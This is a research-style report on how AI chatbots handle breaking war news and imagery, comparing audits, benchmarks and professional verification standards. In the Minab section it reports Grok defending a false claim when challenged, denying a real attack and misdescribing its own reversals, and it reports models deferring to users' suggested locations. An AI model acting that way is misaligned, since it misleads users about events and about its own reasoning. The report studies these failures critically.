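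NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with four propaganda articles and one fact-check passed. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. But the sample was small, and including Yandex, a Russian search engine, may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

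The 7% also excludes the nearly one-fifth of chatbot answers that NPR classed as muddled. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a story, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

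Chatbots handled the monastery much better than the avalanche, partly because the models in NPR's test were probably newer. The evidence online was also different. NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of the kind of claim it was testing, and some of the narratives had circulated for months, whereas a detail that a researcher altered that afternoon would have no fact-check. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others that supports this explanation. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. In the first hours of an event, fact-checkers have addressed almost none of the claims.

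### When reputable outlets repeat a false report

Chatbots can repeat false claims before corrections arrive. In a June 2025 audit, during the war between Israel and Iran, NewsGuard collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots to questions about false claims then in the news. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that 28% of the answers repeated the false claim, 12% gave no verdict and 60% debunked it.

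The false claim that the most chatbots repeated was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Social media posts supported it with a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane icon over Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. By then Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had reported it, so a chatbot that searched the web and preferred established newspapers would have found apparent confirmation. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, which a Flightradar24 spokesman confirmed by email.

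In this case, the prominent pages were wrong, so better retrieval might only have produced more copies of the error. Failures in the BBC test usually happened because the search missed the right page.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of answers that gave no verdict fell from 31% to zero as more chatbots began searching the web, and the share that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard uses different claims each time, so part of the change may come from harder questions.

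Chatbots also differ widely in how often they repeat false claims. In August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), Claude did so in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January 2026, about the same as in June 2025.

### Grading the whole answer

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade 2,709 complete chatbot answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and separation of opinion from fact. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries had asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

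Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, although the figure above is often quoted as if it were an error rate. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for many of these, with 72% of its answers affected, against 24% or less for each of the other three chatbots. Each question also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have added to the sourcing problems, since some broadcasters, including the BBC, restrict automated access to their sites.

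The results for individual questions are more relevant to breaking news. 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, as did 46% of answers about why the US had bombed Yemen, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck in March, two months before the test, and the chatbots still had trouble with the death toll, which had changed many times.

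*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent test of about 3,100 prompts, a third of them on current events. Language models grade the answers against standards that journalists, policy experts and former intelligence staff helped to set. In the May 2026 results, published in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. The figure was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

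This ranking almost reverses the one from February, when Grok 4 scored 95% on the BBC questions and GPT-5 trailed the other new models. OpenAI had released newer models by May, which may explain part of the change. The tests also count different things. A BBC question has one answer, whereas NewsBench checks every factual claim in a response, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error:

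1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The results may also depend on the program that checked the claims, which ran on two OpenAI models that might share some of ChatGPT's blind spots.

NewsBench is also lenient on claims about new events, because its judges mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it and count ambiguous claims as true. An hour after an explosion, a chatbot could invent the name of the unit responsible, and the claim could pass because nobody had yet published evidence against it.

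Forum AI found that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Its definition includes Al Jazeera along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, and many newsrooms would object to treating the three alike. But Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026) reported similar findings from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources also appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

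Links are also a poor guide to accuracy. In the BBC test, GPT-5 linked to a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth of six, while Gemini 3 Pro linked to one in 84.7% and ranked third.

### Where accuracy has risen

Chatbots have become much better at finding facts in recent news. Suzgun and colleagues compare their own results with those from RealTimeQA, a weekly test based on news quizzes. The best systems with web search scored about 60% on RealTimeQA in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. By February 2026, the best scored about 95% on Suzgun and colleagues' questions about stories published the same day. The two tests are not identical, but differences in the questions are unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

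Whole answers have improved as well. In the BBC's own results, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the months between the two rounds of broadcasters' research. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so the study's 45% figure is for products that were by then a year old.

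It is harder to tell whether chatbots have improved at handling false claims. NewsGuard's average barely changed between June 2025 and January 2026. The chatbots in the NPR test did better six months later, but that test covered only the six most popular products and did not include Pi or Perplexity, two of the weakest in 2025. If muddled answers count as failures, about a quarter of the answers in the NPR test still failed.

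AI companies have since replaced the models the BBC tested, and the newest ones may well make fewer of these errors. The percentages for particular products still show how chatbots fail, but they are no longer a good guide to which one to use.

### Which test comes closest to checking a disputed report?

| Test | What the chatbot had to do | Age of the news |
|---|---|---|
| BBC questions | Find a detail in a published story | Hours |
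| BBC questions with a false premise | Notice an altered detail | Hours or days |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Reject state propaganda | Up to seven months |
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | Reject a false claim in the news | Days or weeks |
| EBU and BBC | Write a sound, well-sourced answer | Mixed |
| NewsBench | Write an answer with no false claims, good sources and no political slant | Mixed |

NewsGuard's June 2025 audit comes closest to testing how well chatbots verify breaking news. NewsGuard asked them whether specific reports were true while the war was still going on. In the case of the cargo plane, the chatbots had to deal with the kind of evidence a human checker would have had: a misleading screenshot, a denial from the airline and incorrect reports in two newspapers. The BBC test used fresher news, but reporters had already verified it before the chatbots were questioned.

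However, the audit has a serious gap because all of its claims were false, as were all the narratives in the NPR test. A chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100% on both, but it would also have wrongly denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The ordinary BBC questions were about true events, but none of the five options was "this did not happen", so chatbots' answers could not be recorded as denials. None of these tests measures both how often chatbots accept false claims and how often they reject true ones.

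These results also give little evidence about whether chatbots decline to answer when they should. NewsGuard counts every non-answer as a failure, which is fair for a claim that someone has already disproved but not for one that nobody can yet settle. Suzgun and colleagues did not have people answer the same questions under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether a careful person with a search engine would have beaten 95%.

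A better test would mix true and false reports from the same event, such as the shelled bakery and the rumoured hospital strike in Velm. It would repeat each question as evidence came in, and accept "I cannot tell yet" only until the available evidence settled the question.

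## How well do models judge photographs and videos of war?

Chatbots can describe a war photograph accurately and often work out roughly where an unfamiliar street is. They are much less reliable at judging whether a picture is authentic and whether it shows the event in the caption, which is what people usually want to know. After the US strike on the girls' school in Minab, Grok and Gemini gave false origins for a genuine photograph of the victims' graves and accepted a fake picture of the funeral as real.

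### What a chatbot can do with a picture

A model converts an uploaded photograph into numbers that represent its contents and processes them together with the user's question. This lets it describe the scene, read signs and recognise landmarks. For the photograph of the shelled bakery in Velm, it might list a broken shopfront, dust and evening light. Even if every detail were right, the description would fit hundreds of other streets.

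The model can suggest where the picture comes from by comparing the scene with images and captions from its training data, or by searching the web, usually with a text query based on its own description. A text search returns pages about events that merely fit the description, such as the 2023 bakery fire. Tracing the picture itself requires a reverse image search, which compares it with an index of pictures online and returns pages where the same one has appeared, often with dates. Some chatbots can run a reverse image search, but users often can't tell from an answer whether one took place.

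A model's answer may look like a fact-check whether it is right or wrong. In 2025, Grok mistook a girl in Gaza for a Yazidi girl from Iraq. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, a fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, found a Reuters photograph of a Yazidi girl who bore only "a vague resemblance" to the one in Gaza. Professor Berry, whom AAP consulted, said Grok can reproduce fact-checkers' phrases without doing the checking properly.

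### Reading a hidden watermark

A watermark gives a chatbot firmer evidence than how convincing a picture looks. Google's SynthID adds an invisible pattern to an image when an AI tool generates it, and detection software can find that pattern.

Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the Minab strike. Google's SynthID detector confirmed that Google's own AI had made it, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, which collects fact-checks by European broadcasters. SynthID also works on some images from Google's competitors. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that the image contained a SynthID watermark showing that it was "generated with OpenAI tools", although the national team did hold school bags in memory of the Minab victims in March. Users don't always need a chatbot to find the watermark. AAP's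 *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* reports that a Google Images search revealed one in a supposed photograph of a strike on a US base.

The absence of a watermark proves very little, since many image generators do not add one. Checking for a watermark also cannot expose a false caption on an authentic picture. The same Facebook user who posted the fake base strike shared a video of a real explosion at Jebel Ali port in the United Arab Emirates and attributed it to an Iranian missile. AAP used a reverse image search to find that the explosion happened in July 2021.

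### The graves at Minab

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026. On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of workers digging rows of graves, which he said were for more than 160 girls. Reuters published the photograph the same day, crediting Iranian sources.

According to *Minab Hermud Cemetery*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Gemini and Grok misidentified an authentic photograph of the graves as a picture of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers then verified the location using satellite imagery and related visual evidence.

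People made similar mistakes. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) write in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately called the foreign minister's photograph AI-generated. In India, the lawyer Shashank Shekhar Jha posted that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and more than 600,000 people saw the post. It is unclear where Jha got the idea. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, traced the photograph to Araghchi's post and matched another picture of the burial site to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps.

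Caution about the photograph was reasonable at first, because it came from a government at war and an aerial view of bare earth and graves contains few clues to a particular place. That uncertainty would have justified declining to identify the scene. Instead, the chatbots named another disaster, which amounted to accusing someone, without evidence, of recycling an old picture.

They made the opposite mistake with a fake picture of the children's funeral. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, found that the picture was AI-generated. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find had also described it as AI-generated. Yet Grok and one of the Gemini models identified it as real when Full Fact tested them. Someone who used Grok to check both images could have been misled about each.

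### One school, three attacks

Grok also gave false origins for footage of the school itself. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, documents three answers that Grok gave about the same video within about a day:

- The video showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014.
- The video showed the aftermath of an Islamic State attack on a school in Kabul in 2021.
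- The video was recent and showed the school in Minab.

Only the third answer was correct. The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to a site in Minab on the day of the strike.

When a user asked Grok for proof of its false claim that the video came from Peshawar, it linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. When the user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and even a silver car matched exactly. It then denied that the attack had taken place: "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school."

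Grok's stated reason for placing the clip in Kabul was that only Iranian state media had reported the attack. That could be a reason to wait for confirmation, but it is not evidence that the clip was filmed in Kabul. Grok later described its change of answer as "just updating on verification".

Meanwhile, people used these replies against news organisations that had reported accurately. Social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and others of publishing a fake image of the damage. The picture was authentic, but according to EBU, RTVE's fact-checkers found that Grok had repeated for hours that it was old and had called the media reports a hoax. Grok also treated unsupported messages from disinformation accounts as true. Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, reports that Grok called a video from the Spanish news agency Efe an old clip from Kabul, and that the correction did not spread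 as the mistake had. The German fact-checkers Correctiv rejected a similar claim that the broadcaster ZDF had shown footage from Peshawar, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of fact-checks.

DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the actual footage from Peshawar looks entirely different. A reader could have rejected Grok's answer by comparing the two videos, even without being able to establish where the new one came from.

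### Why resemblance leads to older events

Chatbots have repeatedly placed photographs from several conflicts in the wrong country. Digital Journal reported that in August 2025 Grok identified a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old in Gaza City, as one of a Yemeni girl taken in 2018. PolitiFact found that ChatGPT and Grok had said photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles were taken in Afghanistan.

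| What the picture shows | Where chatbots placed it |
|---|---|
| A girl in Gaza City, August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 |
| Troops in Los Angeles, June 2025 | Afghanistan, 2021 |
| The school in Minab, February 2026 | Peshawar, 2014, or Kabul, 2021 |
| Graves in Minab, March 2026 | Turkey or Indonesia |

In the first three cases, the chatbot chose an older event that had received heavy news coverage, as one would expect from a system that relies on resemblance. A model's training data can contain thousands of articles and captions about Peshawar in 2014 but nothing about a strike that happened after its knowledge cutoff, so the correct event isn't among the possible matches.

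Resemblance is also weaker evidence of location than it seems. Rubble, smoke and a crowd are about equally likely in footage from Peshawar, Kabul or Minab, so even ten such details barely change the probability that a video was filmed in one city rather than another. A sign, roofline or row of trees that exists only in Minab would show that it was filmed there.

A caption can instead bias the answer towards the current news. During the Iran war, Full Fact asked Grok and ChatGPT about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, and both mistook it for a fire in Tel Aviv. The answer may therefore depend on whether the caption or the older event influences the model more.

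### Full Fact's trial

The Glasgow question came from a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026 and reported in August. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim. After publication, they asked again to see whether the answers had changed.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before its articles appeared and six afterwards. The 33 earlier errors fall into these groups:

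| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Called a generated, edited or otherwise fake image or video real | 14 |
| Linked a picture or video to the wrong event, place or date | 10 |
| Took a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called authentic footage AI-generated | 1 |
| Got a document or written claim wrong | 6 |

Several of the chatbots' errors concerned the war. ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israel's missile defences. It also mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of a real Israeli soldier caught in an artillery blast. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv.

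The one error in the other direction came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. People were sharing the video with a false caption, so a user who believed Gemini would have distrusted a misleading post for the wrong reason. False rejections are probably rare in the list because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false. The trial therefore included few authentic pictures with accurate captions that a chatbot could wrongly reject, as happened with the graves.

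The 39 errors don't give an error rate because Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions. They would be about 4% of 1,000 answers, but about 20% of 200. Many of the 39 also cover more than one model, so the number of wrong answers was higher. The list allows a rough comparison between products if Full Fact put every question to every model. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 errors before publication and ChatGPT in nine.

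### What changed after the fact-checks appeared

Full Fact's articles often improved the models' answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself after publication. Grok and one Gemini model also began to reject a fake picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances, citing Full Fact's article. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports a similar change in Grok's answers in 2025, after a Community Note appeared under the generated airport video.

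These corrections show that a chatbot can find and repeat a published verdict, but not that it has become better at judging the picture.

Some errors also persisted. Grok still accepted the human chain as real after Full Fact had debunked it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

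### The companies' objections

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously but objected to two parts of the method. Full Fact had used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model, instead of ChatGPT, the product most people use. It had also given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files.

The objection about links matters more to what the trial measured. A model that can't open a link has to guess from the question and whatever text it can find. When Full Fact asked about a generated image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. Those answers would make sense if neither model had seen the picture. They were still failures, because a model that can't see an image should say so, but they may be weak evidence of how well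 the models judge pictures.

Google replied that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel that does not represent how most people use its AI. The trial included two older 2.5 models, but also Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation. When Google retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when Gemini could have found many of the published fact-checks. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

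### When chatbots disagree about the same picture

Asking several chatbots the same question can reveal that an answer is uncertain. In September 2026, people shared an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Grok also defended details such as Elon Musk's appearance and the utensils in his hand. Gizmodo compared the image with an original Getty photograph.

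One model therefore wrongly accepted the picture, two correctly rejected it and one gave no verdict. Copilot's answer was safer than Grok's, but comparing the picture with the original could have settled the question.

A majority vote among chatbots would have given the right answer for the dinner photograph, but not for an AI-generated picture of Earth that people attributed to the Artemis II moon mission. When Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models about that picture, all four answered that it was real. Chatbots often have similar training data and search the same web, so their answers are not independent checks.

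### Can models spot a generated image by looking at it?

Models catch some generated images, but their success depends heavily on which program made the picture. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested whether six models could identify AI-generated pictures of faces without any outside reference. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 78.8% of the time on average. Pictures made with Gemini 3 were the hardest, and the six models detected only 50.4% of them on average. Models were not significantly better at recognising pictures from their own company's generator. A watermark detector may do better on these images, since it doesn't rely on visible flaws.

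Crisis videos are a closer match to war reporting. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 clips of real events such as wars and disasters. They used video generators to create new footage from the first frame of each clip, producing 16,056 generated clips. These fakes are particularly difficult for a verifier because the buildings in the first frame are real, so matching them to a satellite picture could give the correct location for a video of an explosion that never happened.

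Liang and colleagues tested three kinds of detector, and none worked consistently across the collection. BusterX++, a model trained specifically to detect generated video, caught only 4.1% to 9.1% of the fakes. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In a feed where one video in 20 is generated, a model that labeled every video real would be 95% accurate but miss every fake. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on real clips and on generated clips, so guessing would score 50%. Skyra, another specially trained model, scored only 54.4% to 54.9% on this measure when given frame numbers instead of timestamps.

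People struggled too. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones and 40.7% of those made with Seedance 2.0. On the generated clips that fooled all five reviewers, Gemini's balanced accuracy was only about 55%. So when a user can't tell whether a video is real, the model probably can't either.

Fake videos are even harder to detect after they have spread on social media. When the researchers simulated this spread, the average share of fakes that the specially trained models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Laboratory scores on original files may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will judge a clip that has passed through several platforms.

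Even a perfect detector of AI-generated video would not have prevented Grok's mistake about the Minab footage, because Grok treated the video as authentic and got the time and place wrong.

### Placing a photograph on the map

Models do much better when the task is to estimate a location. *GeoAgent* (2026) let models navigate through scenes to work out where they were. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time, compared with 995.9 km and 7.1% for the human reference. Models now seem suited to making a first estimate, so Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, seems to have been too sweeping when he told Al-Monitor (2025) that asking a chatbot to pinpoint a photograph's origin takes it out of its proper role.

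Half of Gemini's answers were within 5 km, but some missed by so much that its average error was higher than GPT-5 Mini's, which was 900 km. Results also vary between tests. On a standard set of photographs in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash placed only 20.7% within 25 km, compared with 37.8% for GPT-5.2.

Even a good estimate may be too coarse for verification. An error of 5 km can put a photograph in the right town but at the wrong school. A verifier would then need to explore the surrounding streets for a match, which is a separate skill. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in an offline version of Google Street View and found only a weak correlation between how well they located a scene and how well they explored it. Some of the tasks came from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which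 players guess locations from street pictures, so on those tasks the models were compared with experts, a higher standard than ordinary players.

### Checking a location someone has already suggested

People who ask about a war picture usually have a caption, so the model has to check a claimed place instead of finding one. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models on this task with street photographs from 30 cities. The models had to decide whether each photograph was taken within 150 metres of a stated place.

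The researchers measured how well the models separated true claims from false ones with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here, z converts each share into a position on a normal distribution. A model scores zero if it accepts true and false claims equally often, and about 1 if it accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. None of the five models reached 1. When models accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases, so stated confidence did little to help users spot these errors.

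A second experiment suggests why. Zhang and Wang told the models that the user had taken a photograph "near" some place, which was true but imprecise, and asked for the exact location. The models repeated the suggested place almost as often when it was several kilometres away as when it was close. When the image contained few readable clues, the median error equalled the distance between the photograph and the suggested place, because the models were repeating the user's suggestion.

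With clearer images, the error fell to between 24% and 69% of that distance. A warning that the user might be wrong also helped with clear images, but not with unclear ones. The images showed ordinary city streets in daylight. Smoke, darkness and collapsed buildings would probably leave a model with fewer clues and make it rely more on the caption, which is what the user wants to check.

Other methods check a claim against physical evidence. Zhang and Wang describe a 2018 system that estimated the sun's position from a shadow and compared it with the position expected at the claimed time and place. It flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs. If a picture captioned as dusk in Velm had a noon shadow, the shadow would show that the caption was false even if the street looked like the right one.

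A model's guess can still be useful when someone follows it up. In Full Fact's *From London to Java*, coordinates from ChatGPT led fact-checkers to a Street View match outside a school dormitory in Indonesia. The match was for a related clip in a compilation and did not show where the original video came from. The fact-checkers double-checked everything ChatGPT had told them and kept searching for the original.

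## How do the models' checks compare with professional verification?

Professional verifiers and chatbots draw on much of the same material, including news reports, maps and earlier copies of a picture. Professionals check the source, date and place separately, look for independent evidence, and keep a record that others can inspect. Chatbots often skip these steps, or give the user no way to tell whether they followed them. But chatbots answer almost any question within seconds, while professionals check few claims and sometimes publish before they have finished checking.

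### What professionals require before they confirm a report

*Verifying User-Generated Content*, Wardle's chapter in the *Verification Handbook* for journalists and aid workers, sets out four questions about any picture or video from social media: is it the original, who uploaded it, when was it made, and where? A reverse image search can turn up an older copy, and weather records can rule out a date. The main aim is to find the person who uploaded the material and ask where they were standing, what they could see and what camera they used. People who did not film the footage often admit it when asked directly.

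Investigators who may have to defend their work in court follow stricter rules, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) sets out in its *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022). They examine the source, the file and the content, then check whether the three are consistent. For example, if an account claims to be posting from Velm, its other posts should fit that location. OHCHR also advises investigators to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", because the original may have been removed. Even the earliest public copy may not be the original, since someone may have shared the picture privately first.

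News organisations have similar rules. The Associated Press (AP) checks the source and the content separately, and both checks must produce an acceptable result (Poynter, 2012). PBS, the US public broadcaster, generally requires at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before its producers include breaking news. Independence matters more than the number of sources. Two newspapers that quote the same resident about the Velm explosion do not corroborate each other the way two people who saw it from different streets do.

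Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. A story that relies on a single anonymous source needs special authorisation. Journalists should say explicitly what they do not know and prefer being late to being wrong. Reuters allows an exception when a rumour is moving a financial market so violently that it may have to report the rumour before verifying it.

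Wardle advises professionals to assume at first that material from social media is false, and AP tells its journalists not to use anything if they have any doubt about its authenticity. These rules govern what a newsroom publishes, so an editor can hold back a photograph without calling it fake. ChatGPT, by contrast, treated a lack of confirmation as grounds for denial when it told users that the US had not captured Nicolás Maduro.

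Professionals also have to preserve what they find. For evidence in court, OHCHR calls for at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Investigators should also log who collected the item and when, and calculate a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. They keep the original untouched and work on a copy. If a post is likely to disappear, they save it before they finish checking it. Platforms are especially likely to remove graphic footage, which can be valuable for proving a crime.

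When a published report turns out to be wrong, Reuters requires a prompt and clear correction, including in captions and graphics.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence staff often have to pass on a report before anyone can confirm it. Many use the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. It has one grade for the source and another for the information. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* reproduces a version in which the source's grade depends entirely on its previous reporting.

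| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) explains that an F means a source has no track record, not that it is untrustworthy. The resident who photographed the bakery in Velm would get an F, as would most witnesses to a sudden attack. The report might start as F6 because there would be nothing to compare it with. If a hospital and a second witness then confirmed the shelling independently, the rating would become F1, since the information would be well supported even though the resident still had no track record.

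A trusted source can also pass on bad information. Britain's *Telegraph* might earn a B for its past reporting, but its story about a Chinese cargo plane flying secretly to Iran would deserve a 5 once flight histories contradicted it. A chatbot that ranks pages mainly by the publisher's reputation rates the source but not the information, so it would have favoured the false story.

Analysts using the scale are supposed to judge the source and the information independently, but they tend to assign matching grades, such as B2 or C3. In a 1975 test, US Army captains interpreted the codes in two different tasks, and their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in about a third of cases.

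### Stating how likely something is, and how good the evidence is

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive assigns a range of probabilities to each term that analysts may use for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
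| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. ODNI prohibits them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. An analyst might write of the rumoured hospital strike in Velm: "It is unlikely that a shell hit the hospital. Our confidence is low because the only evidence is one anonymous post." Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, since an analyst who puts an event at 99% can hardly have low confidence in that estimate.

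Grok called the generated airport video likely real in one reply and likely fake in another. ODNI defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. By that definition, both replies can't be right for the same evidence, because the probabilities of real damage and of a fake would add up to more than 100%.

The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and identify what would change their minds. If a new judgement differs from an earlier one, they have to explain why. They also must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A chatbot that answered every question about a war with "I cannot verify this" would fail that last requirement.

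These rules came partly from the failure of the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate was flawed, and the search for weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion failed. In 2004, Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

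A reader also has to be able to trace each judgement to its sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgement, an estimate or a level of confidence depends on a source.

### How European broadcasters located the Minab school

After the strike on the girls' school in Minab, members of Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of fact-checkers at European public broadcasters, worked together to establish where it was. EBU summarises their evidence:

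1. Satellite pictures of the area showed that the school stood near two buildings belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
2. Signs in Farsi identified those buildings, as Carlos Baraibar of the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat reported.
3. Eyewitness videos that circulated after the attack allowed the journalists to confirm the area further.

Each kind of evidence made up for a weakness in the others. A satellite picture shows the layout of a site but not the buildings' names. Signs can identify a building but not show that anyone attacked it. An eyewitness video can show destruction but may have been filmed somewhere else. All three could mislead in the same way only if the video came from another place that happened to match the site.

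The broadcasters did not use this evidence to say who had fired. EBU wrote in the first week of the war that the origin of the attack remained unknown and that nobody had claimed responsibility. It attributed the report of three airstrikes to the town's mayor. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS also checked a claim that the Revolutionary Guard had accepted responsibility, and found that no official source had said so. Later reporting described the strike as a US attack, but the journalists could establish that the school was real and in Minab without knowing who was responsible.

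VRT NWS also addressed doubts about the timing of the strike, which happened on a Saturday. Saturday is a school day in Iran, but many social media users thought it unlikely that so many children would have been at school. A chatbot that assumed a European or American school week could have made the same mistake.

Grok treated the reliance on Iranian state media as a reason to place the footage in Kabul, while the broadcasters looked for evidence that did not depend on the Iranian government. However, their published summary gives neither coordinates nor a list of the matching features, so a reader could not repeat the work from it alone.

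### The checks side by side

The failures in this table come from the cases in earlier sections.

| Check | What a professional does | What a chatbot often does | A documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Looks for the earliest copy and contacts the uploader | Searches for text about a similar scene | Grok identified a girl in Gaza as a girl in Yemen |
| Date | Compares weather, shadows and upload times | Picks a well-known event that looks similar | Grok dated the Minab school footage to 2014, then 2021 |
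| Place | Matches fixed features to maps and satellite pictures | Relies on resemblance or on the user's caption | Models repeated suggested locations that were kilometres away |
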